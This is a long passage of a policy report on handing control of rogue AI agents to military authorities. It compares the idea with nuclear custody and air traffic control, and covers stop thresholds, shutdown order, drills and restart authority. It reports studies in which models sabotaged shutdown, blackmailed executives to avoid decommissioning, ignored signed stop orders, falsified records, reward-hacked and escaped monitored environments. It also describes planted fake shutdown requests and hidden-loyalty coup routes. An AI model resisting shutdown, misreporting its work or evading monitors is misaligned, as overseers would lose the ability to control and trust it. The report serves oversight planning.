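The comparison fails partly because running copies of an agent are harder to count than aircraft. An aircraft is in one place, usually shows up on radar, and carries a pilot who wants to land. Once the last one had landed, controllers could see that the sky was clear. An agent's model can run as many copies on different firms' computers, with no screen that shows them all, and an order to every known host would miss copies on unknown ones. The FAA also directs a single national system, whereas the developer, the cloud company and the operator each control only part of an agent.

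### How the military took custody of nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of US nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and allowed the president to transfer them to the armed forces. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), once top secret, describes the long dispute over custody that followed. Because the department was a party to the dispute, the history's judgements deserve more caution than the dates it gives.

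General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's nuclear weapons organisation, argued in 1948 for a single line of authority from the president to the units that would fight. He wrote that when one function has "two masters", people may fail to act because they are confused about what to do and who should do it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had already objected that the weapons were too complicated for the military to maintain. President Truman left the weapons with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

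The design of the bombs later made a compromise possible, because they could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable capsule of nuclear material. From 1950 the military kept bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, while the AEC held the capsules in the United States. Truman released the first capsules to the military in 1951. In September 1952 he approved written rules that let the Department of Defense hold all the weapons abroad and as many at home as military readiness required. But only the president could authorise their use, under whatever conditions he set.

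The AEC's custody of the remaining weapons became increasingly nominal. In 1950 one storage site had eleven AEC staff and about 500 military personnel. The AEC kept the largest weapons, those above 600 kilotons, until 1959. But from 1957 military personnel acted as the AEC's custodians for any of these weapons outside the central stockpile, so members of the military were carrying out what was supposed to be a civilian check on it.

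The procedure for an emergency transfer changed twice. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the custodians. In response, President Eisenhower approved a procedure in 1956 that automatically transferred all the remaining finished weapons as soon as one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. A revised agreement in March 1960 ended the automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority after such a declaration. The military commander at each site had to give the AEC's custodian a signed certificate containing a code word, which the custodian had received separately from the AEC. The department also had to tell the president and the AEC's chairman immediately.

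An agent is harder to divide in this way. The army can store a bomb without using it, but a running agent is already in use, so whoever takes custody has to decide at once whether it may continue. The closest equivalent to the capsule is the agent's credentials. The depot could hold the model while another command held the login to the booking system. This would prevent unauthorised bookings but would not stop the depot from connecting the model to other tools.

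A further problem is that model weights can be copied. When the AEC handed over a capsule, it no longer had it, and it could count the capsules that came back. A developer that delivers its weights still has them, so both sides can run the model. If the army later returns control, the developer cannot tell whether the army has kept a copy. Encryption helps while the weights are in storage, but the computer must decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them.

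| Question | Air traffic plan | Nuclear transfer procedure of 1960 | What an AI handover would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it? | An air defense emergency, or a lesser one on which three departments agree | A declared defense emergency | An event that people can observe before they know its cause |
| Who orders it? | A NORAD or Pacific commander | The Joint Chiefs or a higher authority | A named office whose orders the firm can verify |
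| What passes? | Authority, while staff and equipment stay with the FAA | The weapons, but not permission to use them | A separate entry for authority, credentials, weights and staff |
| Who can still hold it back? | The commander, who sets the restrictions | The president, who can withhold permission to use the weapons | The firm, until the military's own stop works, and then named officials |
| Who settles conflicts? | The commander | The president | One official above both sides |
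| When does control return? | When the commander decides | No automatic return | On a fixed date, with a rule about copies |

### What RAND's exercises found

Nobody has published a test of an AI handover, but RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has examined how officials might respond to agents that no one controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. The groups ranged from one official among twelve people to all officials.

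In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down only the infected machines, but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. The government would depend on the companies that built and ran the machines, some of them abroad. Many participants pointed out that AI expertise is also concentrated in private firms. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis, and thought the United States had neither prepared one nor built the means to carry it out.

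Participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. An attack by China could mean mobilising against it, while an attack by a rogue agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Some actions made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. Participants in one exercise warned that the agents might also have compromised the communications officials would need to coordinate a shutdown.

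These findings are the opinions of people imagining a crisis, and RAND built the agents' spread into its scenario. The findings are good evidence of what some experienced officials believe is missing, but not of whether the military would handle such a crisis better than a firm, because the exercises did not compare the two.

The four exercises belong to a larger series. According to Girven, RAND ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. One scenario concerned the development of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected a large advantage for whoever developed it first favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the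 government's normal procedures. People who think this way might also skip handover steps that look like paperwork, such as recording who may stop the system.

### How transferred control fails

A handover can leave nobody with the right to stop the agent. Suppose the agreement transfers the freight agent to "the army". The developer's on-call engineer loses her authority when it takes effect. The sergeant at the depot has a login but no standing order allowing him to use it, and the colonel is asleep, so the agent runs until morning even though everyone has followed the rules. Naming an official in the agreement is only part of the remedy. Eurasia Review argues that the person with the power to suspend an operation also needs access to the mechanism and a rehearsed recovery procedure.

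Each organisation can also assume that the other will act. After the handover, the developer's monitors may still show some of the agent's activity. An engineer who notices strange cancellations may suppose that the army ordered them or is already dealing with them. The duty officer hears nothing from the developer and assumes that all is well. Nichols expected this confusion from two masters, and it can happen even when both sides are competent and willing to act.

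The firm's engineers may be unable to help once the agent's instructions and logs are classified, because they cannot read them without a security clearance. Clearances are slow (Anthropic's took 18 months), and a foreign engineer may have no prospect of getting one. The army would then have people who can run the agent but perhaps nobody who understands why it is failing. The nuclear rules of 1952 avoided a similar problem by giving the AEC access to weapons in military hands and information about their condition. A handover agreement could do the same for a few named engineers, if they get their clearances before the emergency.

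Delay grows with every level of command. If a depot takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and four officers each take ten minutes to pass it on, the stop order arrives after an hour. Air defense had this problem on 11 September 2001, when requests for fighter jets were supposed to go through FAA headquarters to the Pentagon for approval by the secretary of defense's office. The 9/11 Commission found that when the FAA's command center asked about fighters for United Flight 93, an official at headquarters did not know and said everyone had just left the room. The military first heard about the hijacking four minutes after the plane had crashed.

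Letting junior officers decide is faster but can be dangerous, which may be why the 1960 agreement moved the power to transfer nuclear weapons back up to the Joint Chiefs. Stopping a logistics agent is much less dangerous than releasing a bomb, so the army could safely let a duty officer stop the agent but require a senior officer to restart it.

A commander whose superiors judge her on the mission may keep a faulty agent running, because late deliveries would count against her while the agent's mistakes might harm another command or civilians she never sees. She could give those mistakes too little weight without being reckless. The nuclear record suggests how strongly the people who run an operation can press to remove a safeguard that slows it. In 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the AEC that its continued custody of weapons at military bases served no real purpose, and the Joint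 Chiefs complained that it made units less ready. Their concern was legitimate, and by 1959 they had prevailed.

Secrecy can keep an incident from legislators, even those with a legal right to know. Since 1954 the law had required the Department of Defense to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a specialist committee with its own expert staff, fully and currently informed. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to put complete American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft and missiles that were on alert. Committee members had to go to Europe to find this out. After touring the bases later that year, they reported that nobody had told them promptly and that officials had made many of the arrangements through secret agreements. They also doubted that the alert procedures were legal.

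Courts would have even less chance of learning about a secret incident. A civilian harmed by the agent may never discover that an agent was involved, and if she sues, the government can ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already complaining in August 2026 about an "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House and AI companies worked on secret safety measures.

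### Using the system for personal power

The gravest failure would be a leader who uses the system to gain or keep power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group overthrow a government, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack. They are describing a future risk and do not claim that anyone has attempted such a coup.

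*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. A leader needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and either group can refuse. A summary of the paper on an online forum identifies three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it passes the usual tests and later serves that person. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to outplan and outfight everyone else.

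A handover could make all three easier. It would put a capable model under one chain of command, on networks that outsiders can't inspect, controlled by people who may be able to retrain it. If the army also asked for a version that rarely refuses orders, it would remove one of the few remaining possible checks on unlawful orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but an agent has no such duty and may not have been trained to refuse them.

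Leaving the model with the firm would not remove the danger. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters include the heads of leading AI projects, as well as heads of state and military officials. They want developers to audit their systems for hidden loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share access to their most advanced systems among several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A handover that gives one office the only working copy and excludes outside auditors would undermine most of these measures. But each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model.

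### The case for military control

The armed forces also have strengths that most AI firms lack. They staff command posts day and night with people trained to act on incomplete information, and a named officer is in charge of each watch. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and more than a week later their leaders still did not know about the agents' message board. A watch officer might have misjudged the danger too, but military units usually have written criteria for when to wake a superior.

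Responsibility is also clearer in the armed forces. A soldier who defies a lawful order to stop the agent commits a crime, while an engineer who ignores her manager risks only her job. If the agent threatens a military network or operation, the commander may be the only person who knows what depends on it.

The armed forces have also learned to handle unfamiliar and dangerous technology. Two years after Bradbury doubted that they could maintain nuclear weapons, they had about 1,500 trained personnel to inspect and maintain them. The Department of Defense history concludes that no doubt about their competence remained. The department was judging itself, but by then the AEC was relying on these personnel and had no plan to replace them.

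The later safety record is mixed. The department has acknowledged 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In August 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. Several crews had not done required checks. Good procedures are an advantage, but people can stop following them when nothing has gone wrong for years.

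This experience is most useful for an agent that already runs on military networks or directly threatens them. It is much less useful when an agent escapes a developer's test environment into other companies' systems, because the developer knows the agent, the victims control the affected computers, and the army would first have to learn about both. Military technicians could still help without taking control, as they can in other civil emergencies.

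### Joint consent and single-party stops

One way to guard against these failures is to require joint consent for the agent to keep running. The agent would stop unless both the commander and an official outside her command renewed its permission, for example every twelve hours. The Thor and Jupiter nuclear missiles in Europe had a similar "two-key" arrangement, which gave the allied force and an American custodian joint control of a launch. Joint renewal would extend that idea from a single irreversible act to a system that acts continuously.

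Joint consent would solve the problem of the sleeping colonel, because the agent would stop if nobody renewed its permission, though not until the current period ran out. It also reverses the burden of proof. An article in Eurasia Review argues that when evidence about an agent is missing, the organisation should have to justify the agent's continued authority, instead of carrying on because nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

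Stopping an agent whenever its renewal fails to arrive is not always safe in war, however. If the agent is coordinating a base's defense against missiles, a missed phone call could leave the base exposed, and an enemy could stop the agent by jamming the line. Renewal can also become a formality, because an official who signs twice a day for months without finding a problem will probably stop checking. At least one member of the Atomic Energy Commission had reached a similar view by 1951, calling the commission's custody of nuclear weapons "an empty concept".

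It also matters who the second official is. If that person worked for the developer, the firm would gain the veto over military operations that the June memorandum tries to prevent. If that person were another executive branch official, both officials would answer to the same president. The arrangement would then catch a careless commander but offer little protection against a president who wanted to misuse the system. That protection would have to come from Congress and the courts, which can provide it only if someone outside the executive branch receives the records.

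The alternative is to let any one of several parties stop the agent and require them all to agree before it restarts. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose three officials watch an agent, each has a 50% chance of noticing a real fault, and each wrongly orders a stop in 2% of weeks.

| Rule for stopping | Real faults that go unstopped | Weeks with a mistaken stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one official can stop the agent | 12.5% | About 6% |
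| All three must agree to stop it | 87.5% | Almost none |

The calculation assumes that the three officials judge independently. If they all read the same screen and it is wrong, three officials are little better than one. They should therefore draw on different records, such as the depot's delivery receipts, the booking system's log and the network monitors.

A stop that needs only one official can also be abused. A rival command could use it to win a dispute over shipments, and an attacker would need to steal only one login. To limit the damage, one official could halt the agent for only a few hours and would have to record a reason, and a superior would have to approve anything longer. The developer could take its warnings to any of the officials.

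For freight and office agents, letting a single party stop the agent is the better rule, because staff can do the work by hand during a mistaken pause. If an agent protects people from attack, a single official should be able to switch it to a safer mode, such as recommending actions for a person to approve, but not shut it down completely without a replacement in place.

Joint consent is better suited to extending the handover. A transfer could lapse after 30 days unless the secretary of defense and a civilian official outside the department both renewed it and told Congress why. Under the air traffic plan, only the commander, who benefits from the agent, decides when the emergency is over. Joint renewal would give others a say. The agreement would also have to require the army to delete any copy of the weights it still had when its authority expired, or negotiate a licence to keep it. An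 inspector would need access to check.

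## Deciding, stopping, proving it and restarting

Once it is clear who has authority over an agent, that person has to decide whether to stop it, limit what it may do, or let it continue. She will usually have to choose before anyone knows why it misbehaved.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule is to stop the agent when the probability of serious harm (p) multiplied by the size of that harm (H) exceeds the loss from stopping (C). This is the same as stopping when p is greater than C ÷ H.

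Suppose the army depot's freight agent has started changing bookings without approval. On an invented scale, stopping the agent causes harm of 2, because staff must book by hand and some loads will arrive late. Sending ammunition to the wrong unit causes harm of 200. The threshold for stopping the agent is therefore a 2 ÷ 200, or 1%, probability of that error. If the duty officer puts the probability at 3%, the expected harm of letting the agent run is 6, and she should stop it. At 0.5% the expected harm is 1, and she should let it run.

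H should include only the harm that a stop would prevent. If half of that harm would happen anyway because the agent has already sent the orders, H falls to 100 and the threshold rises to 2%. C should include any damage that the stop causes. Perez explains that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can release the gas that the operators are trying to contain, so they shut it down in a set order. An agent that balances a base's power supply may need the same care.

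Limiting the agent is often better than shutting it down or letting it run unrestricted. Suppose the duty officer can require a person to approve every booking, which costs 0.5 in staff time and prevents 80% of the harm. The table shows the cost of each option plus the harm she should still expect.

| Option | Total if the probability is 0.2% | If it is 2% | If it is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
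| Continue | 0.4 | 4 | 10 |
| Require approvals | 0.58 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Approvals are the cheapest option when the risk is between about 0.3% and 3.75%. A working limit therefore lets the officer tolerate nearly four times as much risk before she has to shut the agent down completely.

If the agent bypasses the approvals so often that they prevent only a fifth of the harm, they are not the best choice at any probability. Because an agent in a control incident has already broken a limit, the officer should rely only on limits that other software enforces, such as a booking system that rejects any change without a person's login.

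### When the cost and the harm fall on different people

The 1% threshold assumes that the decision-maker gives equal weight to every loss. A commander whose superiors judge her on deliveries may not, and the same invented numbers show how far this can move her threshold.

| Who decides | Cost of stopping that this person bears | Harm that this person bears | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
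| Someone who counts everything | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| A commander who bears a tenth of the harm | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| A commander who bears a hundredth of the harm | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| An outside official who gets the blame for harm but not for delays | 0.2 | 200 | 0.1% |

The commander in the third row would not stop the agent even if she were certain of disaster, while the outside official would stop it on the slightest suspicion. This can happen even when both are honest and careful.

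The commander's superiors can correct her threshold without making her responsible for all the harm. If they excuse most of the delays that follow a justified stop, so that stopping counts as 0.2 against her instead of 2, her threshold returns to 1% even if she bears only a tenth of the harm.

A duty officer can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk at two in the morning, so the rule is more useful beforehand. The depot and the people who would suffer the harm can then use it to choose triggers that she can see, such as a booking that changes after she has suspended the agent. People may still fail to act on a clear trigger. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

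### Reasons for letting it run

The operator may object that its work depends on the agent. That disruption belongs in C, but the operator has a lot of influence over how large it is. C is 2 if depot staff still know how to book freight by hand, but it might be 20 if nobody remembers how, which would raise the threshold to 10%. This is why Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential work without the AI. Saul advises incident teams to prepare a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

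An outage at the NSA gives some idea of what working without a system involves. On 17 November 2026 the agency told most staff to stay away and admitted only essential personnel to its campus after NSANet, its classified internal network, went down, according to the Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*, which relays CNN's reporting. The NSA said that its mission-critical capabilities remained operational and that its infrastructure has layers of redundancy.

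No AI agent was involved, and the claim that critical work continued comes from the NSA itself. If it is accurate, the fallback protected the most important work but not most employees' normal working day. A fallback for the freight agent could be similarly modest, with staff booking ammunition, fuel and medical supplies by hand and delaying office furniture.

Investigators may also want to keep the agent running because watching it might show them which machines it has reached or how it communicates with other agents. A sudden stop could leave those other agents undiscovered. This is a good reason inside a sealed test environment, where the agent can't hurt anyone. Keeping the agent running for this purpose requires a different kind of fallback, namely a cut-off that works immediately and someone who watches the agent the whole time.

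Once an agent is affecting other people's systems, leaving it running to study it puts those people at risk for the investigators' benefit. The investigators should instead save a copy of the agent's state, stop the original, and study the copy in a sealed environment with simulated services. If they believe they have to watch the live agent, they should ask the owners of the affected systems first.

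### The order of a stop

Perez found no law that specifies the order in which to shut down the parts of an agent. For the depot's freight agent, a sensible default would be:

1. Halt new tasks. The sergeant pauses the agent's queue so that neither staff nor other programs give it more work.
2. Withdraw credentials. Administrators of the booking system disable the agent's account. They also end any open sessions, because some services let a session continue after the password has changed.
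3. Cut network access. The cloud company blocks the harness's outgoing connections, except the one that carries its logs to a separate store. This closes routes that nobody had listed.
4. End delegated processes. Staff shut down the sub-agents, scheduled jobs and separate programs that the agent started, including any that would begin work when the agent falls silent.
5. Stop the model. The developer ends requests in progress and closes the depot's access.
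6. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the state of each machine before anyone rebuilds it.

Stopping the model comes late in this order because it does not cancel instructions the model has already issued. By the fifth step, anything the model still writes should not be able to reach any other system. If an action is about to cause irreversible harm, the credential for that action should be revoked first, whatever the list says.

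Preserving evidence is the last step because idle machines are easier to copy, but the logs must be protected from the start in case someone cuts the power and corrupts them.

The duty officer does not always have to take all six steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide graduated controls for slowing, pausing, isolating and finally terminating an agent. It also makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. At the depot, that could mean restoring the cancelled bookings.

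The sequence may also have to cover agents that haven't done anything wrong yet. According to The National Law Review, the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and checking whether those agents were involved. Pausing and checking similar agents makes sense when they share the same weights and harness.

### Why an acknowledged order is not proof

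When the duty officer's console shows that the agent has stopped, she knows only that one program received her order, and sub-agents may still be running. The agent's own account is not enough to confirm that they have all stopped, since METR found that some of OpenAI's test agents had falsified parts of their records.

Eurasia Review recommends checking the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register the effects, and keeping their records where the AI can't alter them. For the freight agent, these records might be the booking system's list of active accounts, its log of changes, and the carriers' schedules. If they all show that nothing has happened since the order, the officer has good evidence that the agent has stopped. If one is missing, she should describe control as unverified and keep the agent's permissions reduced.

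A leftover process may still be running even when staff see no activity. If it acted at random times, once every two hours on average (an invented rate), it would have a 37% chance of doing nothing for two hours and a 5% chance of doing nothing for six. Two quiet hours would therefore be weak evidence that it had gone. A job set to run on the first of the month could be inactive for weeks, so staff have to look for scheduled jobs as well as wait.

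### Stand-down drills

A November 2026 article in Homeland Security News Wire proposes testing all this before an agent gets any access to real systems. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to systems and are no longer doing anything. It has to test the agents while they are working together, because testing one at a time can miss what they do as a group. The article's main example is the 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another.

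The depot could run the drill on a copy of the booking system. The sergeant would give the agents a long task, let them create sub-agents and schedule jobs, and withdraw their permission halfway through. Staff would then try every old login and compare the booking system's log with the time of the order. Any change after the deadline would mean the drill had failed, even if every agent had replied that it was stopping.

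Eurasia Review adds that an average stopping time should not hide occasional long delays. If nine drills take five minutes each and the tenth takes an hour, the average is 10.5 minutes. For a commander who needs the agents stopped within 15 minutes, that average looks acceptable despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. The article also calls for a new assessment whenever the organisation changes the model, adds a tool, expands a permission or alters how the agents delegate.

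A drill should test the people too. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests asking how long it would take to replace every credential and when the team last did it "for real rather than on paper". It also suggests asking whether an alert on a Saturday would reach anyone within the hour.

The Boston transit authority's experience is weak evidence that such preparation helps. After the man's death on the escalator, it ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator caught a second rider in July 2026, Perez reports, someone used the stop button within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty for the first victim. Two accidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference, but people seem more likely to use a stop button if they've been told they're allowed to.

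### How much happens before the stop

Stopping an agent takes time at five stages: detecting the problem, escalating it to someone with authority, deciding, executing the stop, and verifying that it worked. The minutes below are invented, and the example assumes that 50 agents each take two actions a minute, 100 in total, until they all stop at the end of the execution stage.

| Stage | Senior officer must approve | Duty officer may act alone | Automatic cut-off |
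| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 20 min | 20 min | 1 min |
| Escalation | 15 min | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 10 min | 5 min | 0 |
| Execution | 10 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Verification | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Time until the agents stop | 55 min | 35 min | 2 min |
| Actions before they stop | 5,500 | 3,500 | 200 |

If 1% of the actions are irreversible, the agents take 55 irreversible actions in the first case and two in the last. If the stop worked, they take no more actions during verification, but if one agent in ten kept running, those five would take another 150 before anyone found out.

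Slowing the agents down can help as much as speeding up the people. If the booking system accepts only one change from each agent every five minutes, 50 agents can take 550 actions in 55 minutes instead of 5,500. This limit would also reduce the harm from a mistaken decision to let them continue.

Real agents can be slower than these. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 actions. Over three days, that averages about four a minute, though the actions may have come in bursts. At that rate, an agent could take about 220 actions during a 55-minute response.

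But a few actions can be enough. In a laboratory test at Booz Allen, a US defense contractor, AI models attacked a simulated factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that one model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to acting inside the zone that controls the machinery. The senior officer in the table would have stopped it about 39 minutes too late. That time comes from a single run, and Booz Allen sells cyber defenses, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

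OpenAI's target of about an hour from first concern to pause is much better than several weeks, but it is still almost four times as long as the Booz Allen run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models under observation.

Warning signs may appear before a violation. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations by drifting agents, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. At two actions a minute, that is less than two minutes' warning, which is enough for an automatic pause but too short for a human chain of approval.

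### Whether models comply with a stop order

Agents would be much easier to stop if they reliably obeyed a shutdown order. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez reports that when Anthropic's researchers placed leading models in a simulated company that threatened to decommission them, the models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The main criticisms of these studies, which Perez also sets out, are that the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how often they would behave this way in real use.

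More recently, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models responded to shutdown requests during ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, they inserted a request partway through recordings of agents at work. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard tests of programming ability, while SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions with coding agents. With six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, there were 63,000 tests in total.

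A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the harness to check a digital signature on the request. The signature let the model tell a genuine order from text an attacker might have planted. The researchers counted postponements, refusals and any attempt to continue the task as non-compliance.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

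| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

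Without signatures, the models that complied most readily with real stop orders were also among the easiest to stop with fake ones. An enemy who could insert a sentence into a shipping file might have halted a logistics agent built on Gemini. Fable 5 kept working after nearly all the fake orders, but also after 23% of the real ones. Signatures appear to reduce this tradeoff, though the runs without them also tested fewer positions and left out a reminder that a check was available.

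Models did not always obey a stop order that carried a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi received an explicit order to stop, along with a warning that it had used 95% of its computing budget, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

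In the runs without signatures, 77% of the non-compliant responses kept going without registering a refusal or delay, so a monitor that checks only for refusals would miss most of them.

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about real shutdowns. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands, so a reply of "terminate" does not show that a running process would have stayed stopped. On SWE-chat, in nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses with a recorded reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, which may be more a clerical mistake than resistance. They tested only programming tasks and did not test whether an agent would try to prevent someone from sending the shutdown order.

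The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other models, acting as judges, rated from 0 to 1 how likely each transcript was to be a test. After the shutdown request, the ratings averaged 0.79 for the recorded sessions in SWE-chat and at least 0.95 for the standard benchmarks. The recorded sessions therefore looked more natural to the judges, but the ratings don't measure what the tested models noticed.

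Even a low rate of non-compliance is a problem when there are many agents. If each of 50 agents has a 3.6% chance of ignoring an order to stop, and they behave independently, the chance that at least one continues is 84%. At 0.3% it is still 14%. Agents that run the same model on similar tasks probably don't behave independently, so a real group might usually stop together, but occasionally many of its members might continue. In either case, the commander needs controls that work without the agents' cooperation.

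### What to keep and repair before a restart

According to the National Law Review, the October guidance says that after the agents stop, operators should preserve the model's weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment, the network logs, and the actions that the controls rejected. The logs should carry timestamps, resist tampering, and let investigators reconstruct what each agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them.

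These duties can conflict with other obligations. Privacy rules or its own retention schedule may require a firm to delete some of the records. A handover agreement that requires the army to delete the weights when its authority expires would need an exception for evidence.

Investigators also need tools that will process the evidence. SC Media reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models hosted by other firms, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's samples from an attacker's. The company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A military unit that depends on a single supplier's model could have the same problem during an incident.

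Under the guidance, operators should rebuild the agent from verified versions of the weights, harness and tools. They should fix or report any flaws the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work. They can then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Whoever approves the restart should document the decision and the remaining risk.

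If trainers penalise a model only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour. The agencies therefore recommend that recovery procedures for incidents during training neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

Repairs can also fail. The NSA's November outage followed an attempt to install a security patch, after which some systems did not restart as expected, according to Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, cited in The Indian Express. The depot should keep booking by hand until the repaired agent has worked properly for a while.

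### Who authorised the pauses and restarts of 2026

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found no rules in them on who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. In practice, the developers mostly made that decision themselves. The table covers the main pauses that ended or took place from July.

| Pause | What stopped | Who ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
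| 12 June to 1 July | Public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 | The commerce secretary withdrew his order, and Anthropic restored the model |
| After the July attack | OpenAI's use of its most capable models in research clusters, for work that could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI, one workload at a time |
| July to August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments | Anthropic |
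| Two weeks in August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | OpenAI, which held its largest planned run until 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI, after testing its own repairs |

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, so during training it can take many actions that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI also restricted internal work on Astra from 7 August, after it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By 19 August some of that work met the new security standards, but Help Net Security reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for safer environments.

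Only the return of Fable 5 depended on a government official. In public statements, the companies attribute the other decisions to the firm as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell whether a security chief, the chief executive or the board had the final say. That matters because a safety team that can pause training has much less power if a product manager can restart it.

OpenAI gave the most detail about its restart on 1 October. It had asked teams of AI agents to try to escape its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said it had found no escape route that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors, which does not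 rule out hidden routes that are harder to use.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported on weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

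Anthropic has been slow to disclose its pauses too. In February 2026 it rolled back some training of Mythos Preview after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its trainers did not intend. In April it froze some of its training environments. Perez notes that the company disclosed neither until 31 August.

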